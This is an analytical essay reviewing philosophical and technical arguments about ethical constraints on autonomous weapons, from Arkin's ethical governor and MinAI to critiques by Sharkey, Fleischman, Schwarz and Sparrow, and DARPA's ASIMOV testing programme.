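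Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) go much further in *The Future of War*, arguing that once robots judge targets at least as well as people and have the laws of war in their code, only those robots should fight, replacing human soldiers. They set aside whether anyone can build such robots. Much of their case therefore amounts to the claim that robots would be preferable to soldiers if they behaved better, which few people would dispute.

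The paper adds a bolder claim, taken from the philosopher Joseph Nadeau, that people seldom act for reasons, whereas a suitably built machine always does. But a neural network's output can have a cause inside the network without any good reason for it. And if people reason as badly as Nadeau thinks, it is hard to see why they should be trusted to write the robot's rules. The paper also suggests that autonomous weapons could deter enemies by threatening to send swarms that poison streams and burn farms, but a robot that obeyed the laws of war could not carry out that threat.

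In October 2015, US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The philosopher Don Howard argues in Dakota Digital Review's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired on the hospital unless a person overrode it. Its rules would normally have included the hospital's coordinates, and its software could have checked the roof for a red cross or red crescent. This is plausible, but as with the cemetery in Arkin's simulation, it assumes the site was on the drone's map, or else that the emblem was visible. Howard also admits that another army could set its robots to fire when in doubt.

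Howard would deal with that danger through Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. He wants common standards and demonstrations in realistic conditions, though he acknowledges worries that some existing reviews are perfunctory and that few states certify that they conduct them. He takes it as obvious that the major powers will never accept a ban. He therefore compares his proposal with autonomous weapons that lack good rules, and almost any working rule is an improvement on that.

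### A weapon that can only call off an attack

A weapon may need much less than a full governor to spare a hospital like the one in Kunduz. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a check they call MinAI, short for "minimally-just" autonomy using artificial intelligence. People choose the target as they do now. If the weapon then detects an unexpected red cross, protected site or sign of surrender in the target area, it aborts the attack. It never proposes an attack or weighs civilian deaths against military advantage. They argue that MinAI is therefore less prone to fatal errors than Arkin's governor, which has to interpret far more.

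A software check meant to stop missiles from hitting protected sites such as hospitals could go into ordinary guided missiles as well as autonomous weapons. It is the easiest constraint to defend because its designers compare a missile that has the check with the same missile without it. If the software fails to detect a hospital, the missile does what it would have done anyway, and if it detects a red cross that isn't there, the army loses a chance to hit a target.

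An enemy could exploit such a check by painting a red cross on an ammunition store, a war crime known as perfidy. Galliott and Scholz reply that armies could ask the Red Cross which sites are genuine. An enemy might also disguise a real emblem so that software missed it. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that a program read them as 45-mile-an-hour speed signs every time. A second team found that a different kind of program, which first locates the sign in the scene, recognised the same altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz blame the first result partly on the researchers cropping the pictures by hand, but they call for more research and want governments to share code and images so that others can look for weaknesses.

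MinAI reacts only to protected objects that the planners did not expect, in order to limit false alarms from perfidy. It can therefore correct a mistake about what is at the target. Its serious weakness is that it cannot stop a deliberate crime, such as an attack on a hospital that the planners know is there.

It would also leave most civilians as exposed as before. The people sheltering below the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia displayed no emblem and were not surrendering. Galliott and Scholz themselves mention a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing, but the train had no protective symbol either, so MinAI would help only if someone added trains to its list.

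An Australian company has built a product on this idea. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, software that looks for non-combatants, injured people, protected symbols and signs of surrender. It alerts an operator when a person or object is off limits, and shows its confidence level and the likely blast damage. It does not block the attack, so it advises a human rather than constraining an autonomous weapon. A former military legal officer supplied scenarios of difficult decisions, and workshops with lawyers and philosophers then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.

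This shows that the developers took the law seriously, but not how well the software works. The project made "improved ethical decision making" one of its main measures of success, yet Roberson and colleagues give no error rates and don't compare operators with and without the software. They describe independent evaluation as part of continuing tests. Bornstein works for Athena AI, and several of his co-authors work for the research centre that helped to design the software. Roberson and colleagues also report that the project's reputation has led to business growth.

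Software can recognise a red cross without its advice changing anyone's decision. McLaughlin (2023) reported on an experiment at the University of New South Wales in which Australian defence cadets worked through scenarios with Athena AI to test whether its advice affected their decisions.

Athena AI's sales sheet, *Athena Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists "faster and more effective sensor to effector cycles" as the first benefit, ahead of better compliance with the law. This means less time between spotting a target and hitting it. A commander could use the time saved to check the target again, or to attack more targets, which might undo the gain in safety.

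### Sparing soldiers guilt

Critics say that constraints ease the guilt of delegating killing to machines. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen counts relief from guilt as a reason to develop autonomous weapons. He starts from a principle Bradley Strawser used to defend drones, that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this to psychological risk, such as depression and post-traumatic stress, and to moral risk, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrong. He argues that a state fighting a just war would have strong reason to use robots even if they obeyed the laws of war only as well as the average drone crew.

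Howard notes that drone operators report high rates of post-traumatic stress, and he thinks this is partly because they watch their targets for hours and get to know their families. He too counts sparing operators psychological damage and "moral corrosion" as a gain.

Riesen illustrates his point about culpability with an imagined drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides or a panel of 11 people votes, and in both cases the strike would be wrongly approved. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks culpability, like pain, gets worse faster than its amount increases. If its badness rose with the square of the amount, the badness would be 121 for one person with 11 units of culpability, but only 11 in total for 11 people with one unit each. He argues that robots would likewise spread blame among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

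But blame does not shrink just because more people share it. If 11 people knowingly vote for a wrongful killing, each may be as culpable as a commander who ordered it alone. Riesen accepts that a drone pilot who feels less responsible might kill more people unjustly. He dismisses the problem for robots because a robot's behaviour does not depend on whom we blame. Blame might still affect how people behave when they launch the robot or decide how many civilian deaths to tolerate. Experiments on delegation and blame can test this, and the results matter a great deal to his argument.

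Guilt may not always be a harm to prevent. An artillery officer who shells a house because headquarters sent the wrong coordinates may have nightmares for years without having done anything wrong, and sparing him that is good. But an officer who shelled the house without bothering to check has reason to feel guilty. A pill that removed his guilt would ease his pain without helping the people in the house. His guilt is how he recognises what he did, and it may lead him to report the attack, apologise to the survivors or check next time.

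Riesen assumes a robot that is only as careful as the drone crew it replaces, so in his argument the same number of civilians die wrongly. His best defence is that a robot, unlike the pill, can prevent culpability as well as the feeling of guilt. If everyone took proper care and the robot still failed, nobody has anything to feel guilty about. Where somebody was careless, Riesen wants the blame to move from young soldiers to the companies and governments behind the war. That would be fairer, because these soldiers now carry much of the burden for decisions that others made. But he says only that the guilt will "hopefully" move with the blame. If it doesn't, the robot, like the pill, removes the feeling and leaves the culpability. Relief from trauma and undeserved guilt counts in favour of the weapon, but relief from deserved guilt counts only if fewer wrongs are committed.

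### Compared with what?

Much of this disagreement is about what the constrained robot should be compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 missions kill ten civilians if infantry carry them out, six if remote pilots do, twelve if an unconstrained robot does and seven if a constrained one does. The constrained robot is then better than the infantry and the unconstrained robot, but worse than the pilots. It is also worse than calling off the missions, unless that would let someone else kill more than seven people. Howard mentions intervention to stop a genocide as a case where not fighting could lead to more deaths.

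The right comparison depends on who is deciding what. An engineer who can add MinAI to a missile already in service should compare it with the same missile without MinAI. A general with an approved mission should compare the robot with the soldiers and drones available for it. A parliament deciding whether to buy the robots must also ask how many missions it would approve without them. Simpson and Müller's *r*₁ suits the general better than the parliament. They say the worry that such weapons make war too likely is serious, but they don't resolve it.

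Müller accepts that robots would make war more likely in the short run and that killing becomes easier when a commander can pass the order to a machine. He still expects them to do more good than harm, partly because he thinks they would add little to the effect that remote-controlled weapons already have. Riesen similarly replies that the objection about making war more likely applies to any technology that makes war safer for soldiers. But if drones have already made governments too ready to attack, they are a poor baseline for judging the next weapon. An army could go from piloted aircraft to drones to autonomous robots, each only slightly more tempting to use than the last, and end up fighting wars it would never have started with piloted aircraft.

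## The objection that coded ethics is wishful thinking

The case for a constrained robot assumes that its rules would work, whatever the robot is compared with. Noel Sharkey (2012) argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that much of the confidence in such rules comes from vocabulary. People call robots "ethical" or "humane", and then assume they have the abilities a person would need to deserve those words.

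### The names programmers choose

This complaint began inside artificial intelligence. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) objected to colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. They were naming the code after what they hoped it would do, when the program might understand nothing. He called these names wishful mnemonics and warned that a researcher who used them "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested renaming the code G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. According to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), Melanie Mitchell later used his phrase for a common fallacy in thinking about AI.

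*Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, published in AISB Quarterly in May 2013, applies McDermott's test to Ronald Arkin's claims. Arkin had written that robots "can be more humane in the battlefield than humans", and that a robot made to obey the laws of war "does exhibit compassion". The paper compares Arkin's guilt score to a thermostat, which cuts the heating at a set temperature, and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name that few ministers would associate with a conscience.

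Sharkey also uses the example of a thermostat. The owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating until elderly residents get hypothermia, and the law then forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The thermostat carries out a moral decision that people made, so nobody would call it ethical. Sharkey thinks the same is true of a governor on a weapon. He quotes a Pentagon advisory board, which warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners distracts from writing good rules of engagement and making sure people use the machines properly.

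But a system's name does not change what it does. If Arkin's team had named their governor G0034, it would still have blocked the simulated attack on the funeral, and Arkin could still claim that armies using it would kill fewer civilians. The new name would only make it harder to infer from "the robot is ethical" that "we can trust the robot in situations that nobody planned for".

Some of the governor's technical names are more misleading than "guilt". Its rule on cultural property contains the term TargetDiscriminated. A lawyer might take this to mean that someone has established that the target is lawful. In the program it means only that the perception software labelled the target with high enough confidence. "Damage to the hospital", which left out the patients, is similarly misleading.

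### Facts the governor cannot check

Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" because it works from facts that other software has to supply. It has no camera of its own and cannot tell an elderly woman in a wheelchair from a tank. Sharkey goes too far when he adds that it has no inference engine, since Arkin's prototype contained a simple logic interpreter. But he is right that the governor depends on other software, and Arkin's team acknowledged this when they called accurate target discrimination in the fog of war "a major assumption" of their research.

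Sharkey doubted that assumption partly because, he wrote, sensors in 2012 could show that something was a person but not much else. He also pointed out that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants, so soldiers have to use common sense to tell who is a civilian, and machines lack it.

The law makes the definition even harder, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm, would do so directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. A man driving a lorry of shells to a gun that is firing would meet these tests, while one driving flour to the bakery that feeds the gunners would not, though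 the two look alike from the air.

Software that learns from labelled pictures avoids part of this objection, because nobody has to write a definition for it. But people still have to label the pictures, and if they cannot tell shells from flour in a photograph, they cannot teach the software to do so.

Even accurate software can be misleading where civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters as fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. In a town with 20 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it would flag 19 fighters and 50 civilians, so 72 per cent of the people it flagged would be civilians. At a remote camp with 20 fighters and 10 civilians, it would flag one civilian for every 38 fighters. Arkin's certainty threshold would therefore protect the townspeople only if the software's certainty values reflected the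 likely ratio of civilians to fighters in the town.

The robot's own side may also deceive it. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that this danger is greatest when an operator wants the robot to do something unethical, because the operator then has a reason to supply false facts. The paper concludes that the robot would need to infer what its operators believe and intend. Arkin's governor cannot do this, so it cannot detect when someone exaggerates a target's importance.

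### The easy and the hard proportionality problem

Sharkey accepts that computers can help people choose and aim a weapon so that fewer bystanders die. The US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. Sharkey calls this task the easy proportionality problem. In his example of an attack near a school with 200 children, the right software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard proportionality problem is deciding whether to attack at all.

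Legally, choosing the less harmful bomb falls mainly under the duty to take precautions. The hard problem is proportionality, which requires judging whether the deaths of 50 children would be excessive relative to the military advantage. That advantage can depend on events far from the target. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* mentions a strike that might set back the attacker's own aims because of its effect on local people.

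Arkin's governor would return an answer for the school. If 50 dead children counted as high collateral damage, its table would permit the attack only against a target of the highest importance. But people wrote the table and set the target's importance, so they would have settled the hard problem beforehand for a whole class of targets.

A defender of the governor could say that the commander should do the weighing and the machine should carry out her decision. That works as long as her reasons hold. Suppose she accepts a risk to two civilians in order to destroy a fuel tanker supplying an enemy attack planned for dawn. If the enemy cancels the attack at midnight, destroying the tanker is worth much less, but the tanker looks the same to the drone's sensors. The drone could check with her before firing if it had a radio link, but then a person would be approving the attack and the drone would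 no longer be an autonomous weapon.

### Law that people have to interpret

The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks the difficulty lies in the law as much as in the software. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, quotes his description of the laws of armed conflict, just war theory and rules of engagement as a "hodge-podge of laws, rules, heuristics, and principles". Asaro argues that these rules regulate conduct mostly by making people think about the ethics of their actions, rather than by dictating a specific action in each situation. He adds that rules of engagement also reflect politics and public relations, and often seem vague to the soldiers who must follow them.

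The objection is strong against coding a word like "excessive" but weaker against coding a list of hospitals. Leaving a rule vague is also risky, because a ruthless commander can read it loosely in the middle of a battle. Coding the rule fixes one reading in advance, when lawyers have had time to argue about it. But if they choose a bad reading, every copy of the weapon will follow it.

In *Issues in robot ethics*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) start from the logician Arthur Prior's 1949 remark that we could infer our obligations automatically if we had complete knowledge of the situation and of the relevant moral rules. They think this would take a God's-eye view, and they connect it with the frame problem in AI, which is roughly how a program can work out which facts matter to a decision when almost any fact might. Their solution is to build robots for a restricted domain, within a limited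 place and time. They expect that people will always be able to find cases outside that domain that the robot gets wrong.

Fleischman cites an earlier version of this argument to support his view that the governor is a fantasy, a harsher verdict than Gerdes and Øhrstrøm reach. But soldiers don't have a complete description of the battlefield either, and if acting rightly required one, nobody could do it.

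But people and programs cope differently with a missing fact. A soldier who sees mourners around an open grave can recognise a funeral even if the cemetery is not on his map, but Arkin's governor could not. Its designers could add a rule about funerals and another about weddings, but someone would have to think of each case first.

### A choice that no program can always get right

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, construct a situation in which one of two choices is clearly right, the robot has all the information and nothing happens by chance. They prove mathematically that even in this situation, no program can always find the right choice.

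In their story, an engineer with a villainous past delivers software to control a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot has to decide whether to keep her in custody. It should detain her if any signal would make the software send a train towards people working on the track, and let her go otherwise.

The proof rests on the halting problem: will a given program, run on a given input, eventually stop, or will it run for ever? Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the result that no program can answer this correctly in every case. The argument goes as follows:

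1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code. D then does the opposite. If H answers "it stops", D runs for ever, and if H answers "it runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own code. If H answers that D stops, D runs for ever. If H answers that D runs for ever, D stops.
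4. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

In the railway case, a programmer can take any program B and any input y, and write switch software that runs the first *n* steps of B on y when it receives a signal *n* digits long. The software sends the train towards the workers if B stops within those steps, and the safe way otherwise. It always finishes, in a time roughly proportional to *n*. But it is dangerous exactly when B eventually stops, because a long enough signal will then trigger the crash. A robot that could always identify dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

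Englert and colleagues also give a military version. In it, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles, and army drones land on suspicious cars, buses and lorries to inspect the code. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. It does not estimate how often a checker would be wrong about the programs it had to check in practice, and Englert and colleagues concede that the cases it would get wrong might be rare and artificial. A cautious robot could also release only engineers whose software it could prove safe. It would detain some innocent people, but it would never let dangerous software onto the railway. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers of autonomous weapons supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets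 its specification.

People seem to face the same limit. Suppose the switch software contains a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to prove or disprove for more than 250 years when Englert and colleagues wrote. A human guard who found this program would have been no more able than the robot to tell whether it would stop. Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the human guard, so their proof gives no reason to prefer a soldier to a machine.

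The story also has little to do with the confusion of war, although Fleischman uses it to argue that algorithms cannot cope with a complex battlefield. The robot in the story has every relevant fact but cannot draw the conclusion. Arkin's governor can draw conclusions easily because its rules are short logical statements, but some of the facts it needs may be missing or false.

Englert and colleagues fear that a government might excuse a massacre as a "provably" unavoidable malfunction. The limits of the proof would also undermine that excuse. If a drone bombed a bus, for example, the government would have to show that the cause was an undecidable problem rather than a blurred image.

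*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) applies the halting problem to machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up, and concludes that they cannot be moral agents. This does not settle whether an army using such machines would kill fewer civilians.

### Judging robots by human standards

Arkin requires only that a robot do better than soldiers. That standard answers the formal arguments well, since they show only that a program will sometimes fail, but it does not answer Sharkey, who doubts that robots would outperform soldiers. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* also denies that human failure is a reason to automate. It recommends finding out when soldiers' legal and ethical reasoning fails, then improving their training and supervision.

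Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, writing about robots in general, think it reasonable to demand more of them than of people. With weapons, a particular reason to do so is that a thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers make mistakes at different times and for different reasons. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 2 per cent of the vehicles they meet and drones only 1 per cent, but all the drones' errors come from mistaking one model of tractor for a rocket launcher. Despite their lower average error rate, the drones might attack every tractor of that model in the district on the first day of the harvest.

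### Keeping the weapon away from hard cases

Armies could also use autonomous weapons only where hard judgements seldom arise. A gun that defends a warship against missiles needs little information to identify its target. An object skimming the waves towards the ship at twice the speed of sound is not a fishing boat or an airliner. This is close to the restricted domain that Gerdes and Øhrstrøm recommend, and a limit on where a weapon may operate is one of the easiest to code.

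Even at sea, civilians can be mistaken for attackers. In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner, over the Persian Gulf. The crew made the decision, but Fleischman partly blames a software error. Three ships were sharing radar data, and the system gave the airliner a tag it had used within the previous hour for a friendly fighter coming in to land. This made it possible to misread the airliner's path as an attack. An automatic weapon using the same data could have made the same mistake, even if a rule had confined it to the sea. It would also have needed a rule to ignore anything that flew like an airliner, whatever its tag.

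Confining robots to settings with few civilians also weakens Arkin's argument. He began with soldiers who mistreated civilians in Iraq, where troops met civilians every day. An anti-missile gun is rarely used near them, so it can prevent few atrocities. A robot's rules are most reliable in such settings, where soldiers' cruelty matters least, but Arkin hoped robots would improve on soldiers in the places where it is hardest to tell civilians from combatants.

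### From naming to measuring

In 2012 Sharkey thought that machines might achieve limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. Some of this ability seems to have arrived much sooner, in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia and in Athena AI's software. Sharkey's objection about crude sensors is therefore weaker now. But neither example shows how often the software is right, and a program that can recognise a propane tank may still be unable to tell whether a lorry driver is taking part in the war.

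Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, weaken the objection about interpretation because they can process legal texts and descriptions of an attack in ordinary language, so nobody has to turn "excessive" into a logical formula. They also make McDermott's warning more pressing, because a model can write "the expected harm would be excessive" whether or not it has weighed the harm. Testers could change one fact at a time, such as the number of children in the school, and check whether the answer changes when it should. A model that passed would still need someone to give it an accurate description of the attack.

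The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is paying for attempts to measure such abilities. In December 2024 it announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, each for a different way to assess whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms (DARPA, 2024). The acronym recalls Isaac Asimov, who wrote many stories about robots whose built-in laws lead to trouble. According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, contractors have to build prototype simulators that generate many versions of a scenario, at increasing levels of ethical difficulty. Military testers would then have a common way to describe how hard a scenario is and how well a weapon performs in it.

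The scoring method that Arkin and colleagues propose starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and splits it into five claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. These are split further until each claim is small enough to prove with evidence. The weapon's score depends on the ethical difficulty of the mission, the weapon's ethical capability as judged from material such as its design and test documents, and its behaviour in simulation. The simulator records what the weapon sensed and how it reasoned about the context and the attack, which should help testers tell whether a wrongful attack came from inaccurate perception or a faulty rule.

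This is much closer to what McDermott wanted, because it requires observations to support the word "ethical". The structure of claims was still under development when Arkin and colleagues wrote, and they do not give the formula for combining the score's three parts. Fleischman had complained that people who called for testing autonomous weapons never suggested how to test them in war conditions. Simulation only partly answers that complaint, because it covers only the variations its designers have allowed for, and an enemy will look for others.

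The scores would be most useful for the easier problems. A score above the legal minimum represents a percentage improvement on it, which makes sense for a weapon that overlooks 20 per cent fewer red crosses. In Sharkey's school example, a military lawyer would first have to decide whether the target was worth the lives of 50 children, and the simulation could then measure only how closely the weapon followed that decision.

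## The objection that constraints rationalise automated killing

Even a perfect test score would not satisfy every critic. Some object to constraints that work, because they expect the reassurance to do more damage than the rules prevent. Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University in Pennsylvania, calls research on Arkin's governor an "ethical smoke-screen" that legitimises the development of killing machines. This kind of objection contains four claims, which critics often run together:

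1. Constraints ease the guilt of people who build or use the weapons.
2. They win money and public acceptance for research on the weapons.
3. They turn the question of whether to kill into one of technique.
4. They make war itself easier to tolerate.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, an ethical governor might ease the conscience of the engineer who built a drone, while voters still oppose the drone.

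### Easing guilt

Fleischman suggests that "one possible motivation" for funding the governor is that it serves as "a salve to the consciences" of researchers who take public money for work they know to be destructive. An engineer who would be ashamed to build a machine that kills people can tell himself that his work saves lives. Fleischman offers this as a guess and cites no interviews or letters to support it.

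The claim is more plausible about people who use the weapons. In 1956 the German philosopher Günther Anders described computers as "electronic conscience automatons". He thought people would be relieved to hand them hard decisions. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz applies this to the governor, which shows an operator on screen whether the robot has permission to fire. She points out that people tend to trust computers, especially when short of time. The screen would not show whether the software had mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a fighter, or whether someone had set the acceptable level of civilian harm too high, so an operator could feel cleared to fire when nobody had checked for either error.

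A post on OxPol, an Oxford politics blog, goes further and argues that a governor's shots would match what the law allows without anyone having judged that this particular person should die. Similarly, a stone never commits murder, but nobody credits it with obeying the law. The engineers would be responsible for what the drone could do, but they would not have judged the person it killed. This argument leaves out the commander, who did judge that the mission was worth launching, though she judged only a category of targets and may never learn who was in it.

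Arkin's responsibility advisor could increase operators' guilt, because someone who has typed their name into it may find it harder to blame the machine afterwards. Or typing the name may become a habit, like accepting a website's terms. Schwarz raises a third possibility, that the operator becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. In that case, the people who bought the machine would be relieved of guilt instead of the operator.

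### Winning money and acceptance

Scientists can refuse to work on a weapon. The computer scientist David Parnas withdrew from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield nicknamed Star Wars, and explained why in a letter and a series of papers in 1985. Fleischman wants his colleagues to refuse to work on the governor too. A researcher who would never program a robot to shoot might be willing to program it to hold fire. Her work would still help the project, and because Arkin designed the governor as an add-on component, an army could later leave it off.

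People who sell weapons use ethical language. Schwarz's *On the new demise of ethics* reports that a 2024 panel at an AI exhibition in Washington predicted that future wars would be extremely lethal but precise and humane. The head of a company that makes targeting software told the audience, "The peace activists are actually the pro-war activists, and we're the peace activists!" Opponents of a ban also make ethical arguments. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a group that campaigns for prohibitions, describes opponents who call any prohibition morally counterproductive because robots would commit fewer war crimes.

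None of this shows that ethical language persuades buyers. Athena AI's sales sheet listed speed ahead of legal compliance, presumably because the company knows its customers care more about speed. Armies also have other reasons to want autonomy. Sparrow (2016) lists several in *Robots and respect*: enemies can jam a remotely piloted drone's link, air combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, and operators cost money.

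Fleischman's own history of the Packbot, a small ground robot that American troops used in Iraq, supports Sparrow's point. Soldiers first thought of it as a "mobile pair of binoculars". Then it acquired arms for defusing bombs, and a more heavily armed successor followed. The wish to keep soldiers out of danger was enough to drive these changes, even without an ethical governor.

The claim about money and acceptance is strongest for people who feel free to say no, such as university researchers and voters in a country at peace. An army that keeps losing drones to jamming would probably buy autonomous ones even if they had no ethical software.

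### Turning killing into a technical problem

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became a critic of his own field, wrote in 1976 that some uses of computers are obscene, including any project to replace a human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Fleischman puts autonomous weapons in this class because he thinks soldiers owe respect even to the enemies they kill. He also uses Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. A program can decide that a target falls in the permitted part of a table, but choosing would include asking whether anyone should be using the table.

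Schwarz explains how the technical question can replace the moral one. Planners turn the question of how many civilians they may kill into a collateral damage estimate, and the discussion moves to whether they followed the process correctly. She fears that the values in such a process become variables that people adjust to suit their aims. This could easily happen with Arkin's table. An officer who would never say "kill those fifty children" might be willing to raise a target's importance from 3 to 5.

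Schwarz sees the same habit of mind in the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It asked people whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash, and collected almost 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. The researchers said policymakers should not simply follow the results. She worries that people will do so anyway and mistake a popular preference for an ethical argument.

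Arkin is concerned with soldiers who kill in anger. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 what weakens people's usual inhibitions against violence. He named three processes:

- **Authorisation.** Someone in authority approves the killing, and the people who carry it out feel that the decision was not theirs. Renic and Schwarz think a computer that seems cleverer than its operator can have the same effect.
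- **Routinisation.** An organisation splits the work into small steps. Each person concentrates on doing one step well and has fewer occasions to ask what it is for.
- **Dehumanisation.** The killers stop seeing their victims as people. Renic and Schwarz argue that software which picks out human targets from sensor data treats them as objects from the start.

They deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. Their closest comparison is with the Vietnam War, in which the Americans under Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, measured progress by counting enemy dead. This gave units a reason to kill more people and call them enemies. Wayne Smith, a medic, later spoke of "a real incentivizing of death". Anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes was seen as a potential enemy.

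But a body count rewards killing, whereas a governor only forbids it, so the comparison works only if people treat a limit as a target. If a rule allows up to ten civilian deaths and officers stop worrying about any strike expected to kill nine, they are using the limit to approve deaths as well as to prevent them.

Renic and Schwarz's example of the American drone programme supports both sides of the argument. One intelligence source said that analysts called a target a "selector" and stopped using his name. Barack Obama said that the machinery "started becoming too easy", and that he had to reform the process to remind everyone that "this isn't target practice". Obama's remedy for routine killing was therefore to constrain it. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge in a footnote that the dehumanisation happened mainly among policymakers, while many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy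 and strain. Autonomous weapons would remove the crews, who watched their targets for hours.

Many civilian deaths result from misidentification rather than rage or cold routine. Renic and Schwarz cite Larry Lewis's finding that misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. Better perception software might prevent some of those mistakes, even if Kelman is right.

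The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objects that autonomous weapons only carry out targeting rules that people wrote and do not decide anything. Renic and Schwarz accept this but call it incomplete. Engineers train machine-learning systems as well as programming them, so the weapon may fire because of a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Respect for the enemy

Suppose the governor worked perfectly and the robot killed only enemy fighters. Sparrow thinks something would still be wrong. He builds on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we do to another person intentionally, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". The argument runs as follows:

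1. An attacker must relate to the people he attacks as human beings.
2. The duty of distinction depends on this relationship. When an attacker asks whether someone is a civilian, he acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked.
3. If a robot picks the target, no person asks that question about him.
4. The attack therefore fails to respect him, however accurate the robot is.

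If Sparrow is right, a governor cannot solve the problem, because it makes the robot more accurate without restoring the relationship. Calling such a robot ethical would answer a different objection from the one that matters.

Sparrow himself identifies step 3 as the weak point. We could regard the robot as a tool that a commander uses to kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the missile officer can respect his enemies, it is unclear why a commander who launches a robot cannot. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins also note that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a robot or a human kills a soldier. They ask whether the usual objections apply just as much to long-distance weapons that people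 guide.

Sparrow falls back on convention. The laws of war forbid soldiers to mutilate corpses, though the dead feel nothing, because people understand mutilation as contempt for the dead person's humanity. He thinks people similarly understand killing by robot as treating someone like vermin, and he cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to it. He admits that a case built on convention is "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer", but considers it strong enough to support a treaty.

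On Sparrow's fallback account, killing by robot expresses disrespect because of convention, and conventions change. Simpson and Müller expect the horror of killer robots to fade as people get used to them. If it did, killing by robot would no longer express disrespect on this account, and one of the main reasons for thinking it wrong would be gone. Anyone who persuades the public that robots can be ethical may contribute to this change. Sparrow's argument therefore makes it especially important to know whether constraints make people more likely to accept the weapons.

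The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* questions whether dehumanising war would be so bad if it made war less cruel. Sparrow thinks counting deaths is not enough. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. That is true of the soldier, but a general who has to send somebody, and picks the robot because it makes fewer mistakes, has not been negligent in the same way.

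### Making war tolerable

Fleischman thinks the technical arguments about governors don't address the main point. If engineers managed to reduce war to an exchange of "ethically justifiable" automatic gestures, he writes, they would have "domesticated" it, and people would come to accept it as a permanent condition of life. Arkin wants military robots to save lives in each battle, but Fleischman replies that they also make it easier to go to war, so they reduce killing "in retail" and make it more likely "in wholesale". He quotes Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, who said it was good that "we find war so horrible", because otherwise we would become fond of it.

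He even suggests that atrocities by otherwise decent soldiers serve as a warning to anyone thinking of starting a war. This is a terrible reason not to prevent them, because it would use the victims to teach everyone else a lesson. It is also doubtful that such warnings work, since Europeans remembered the First World War well in 1939 and still went to war.

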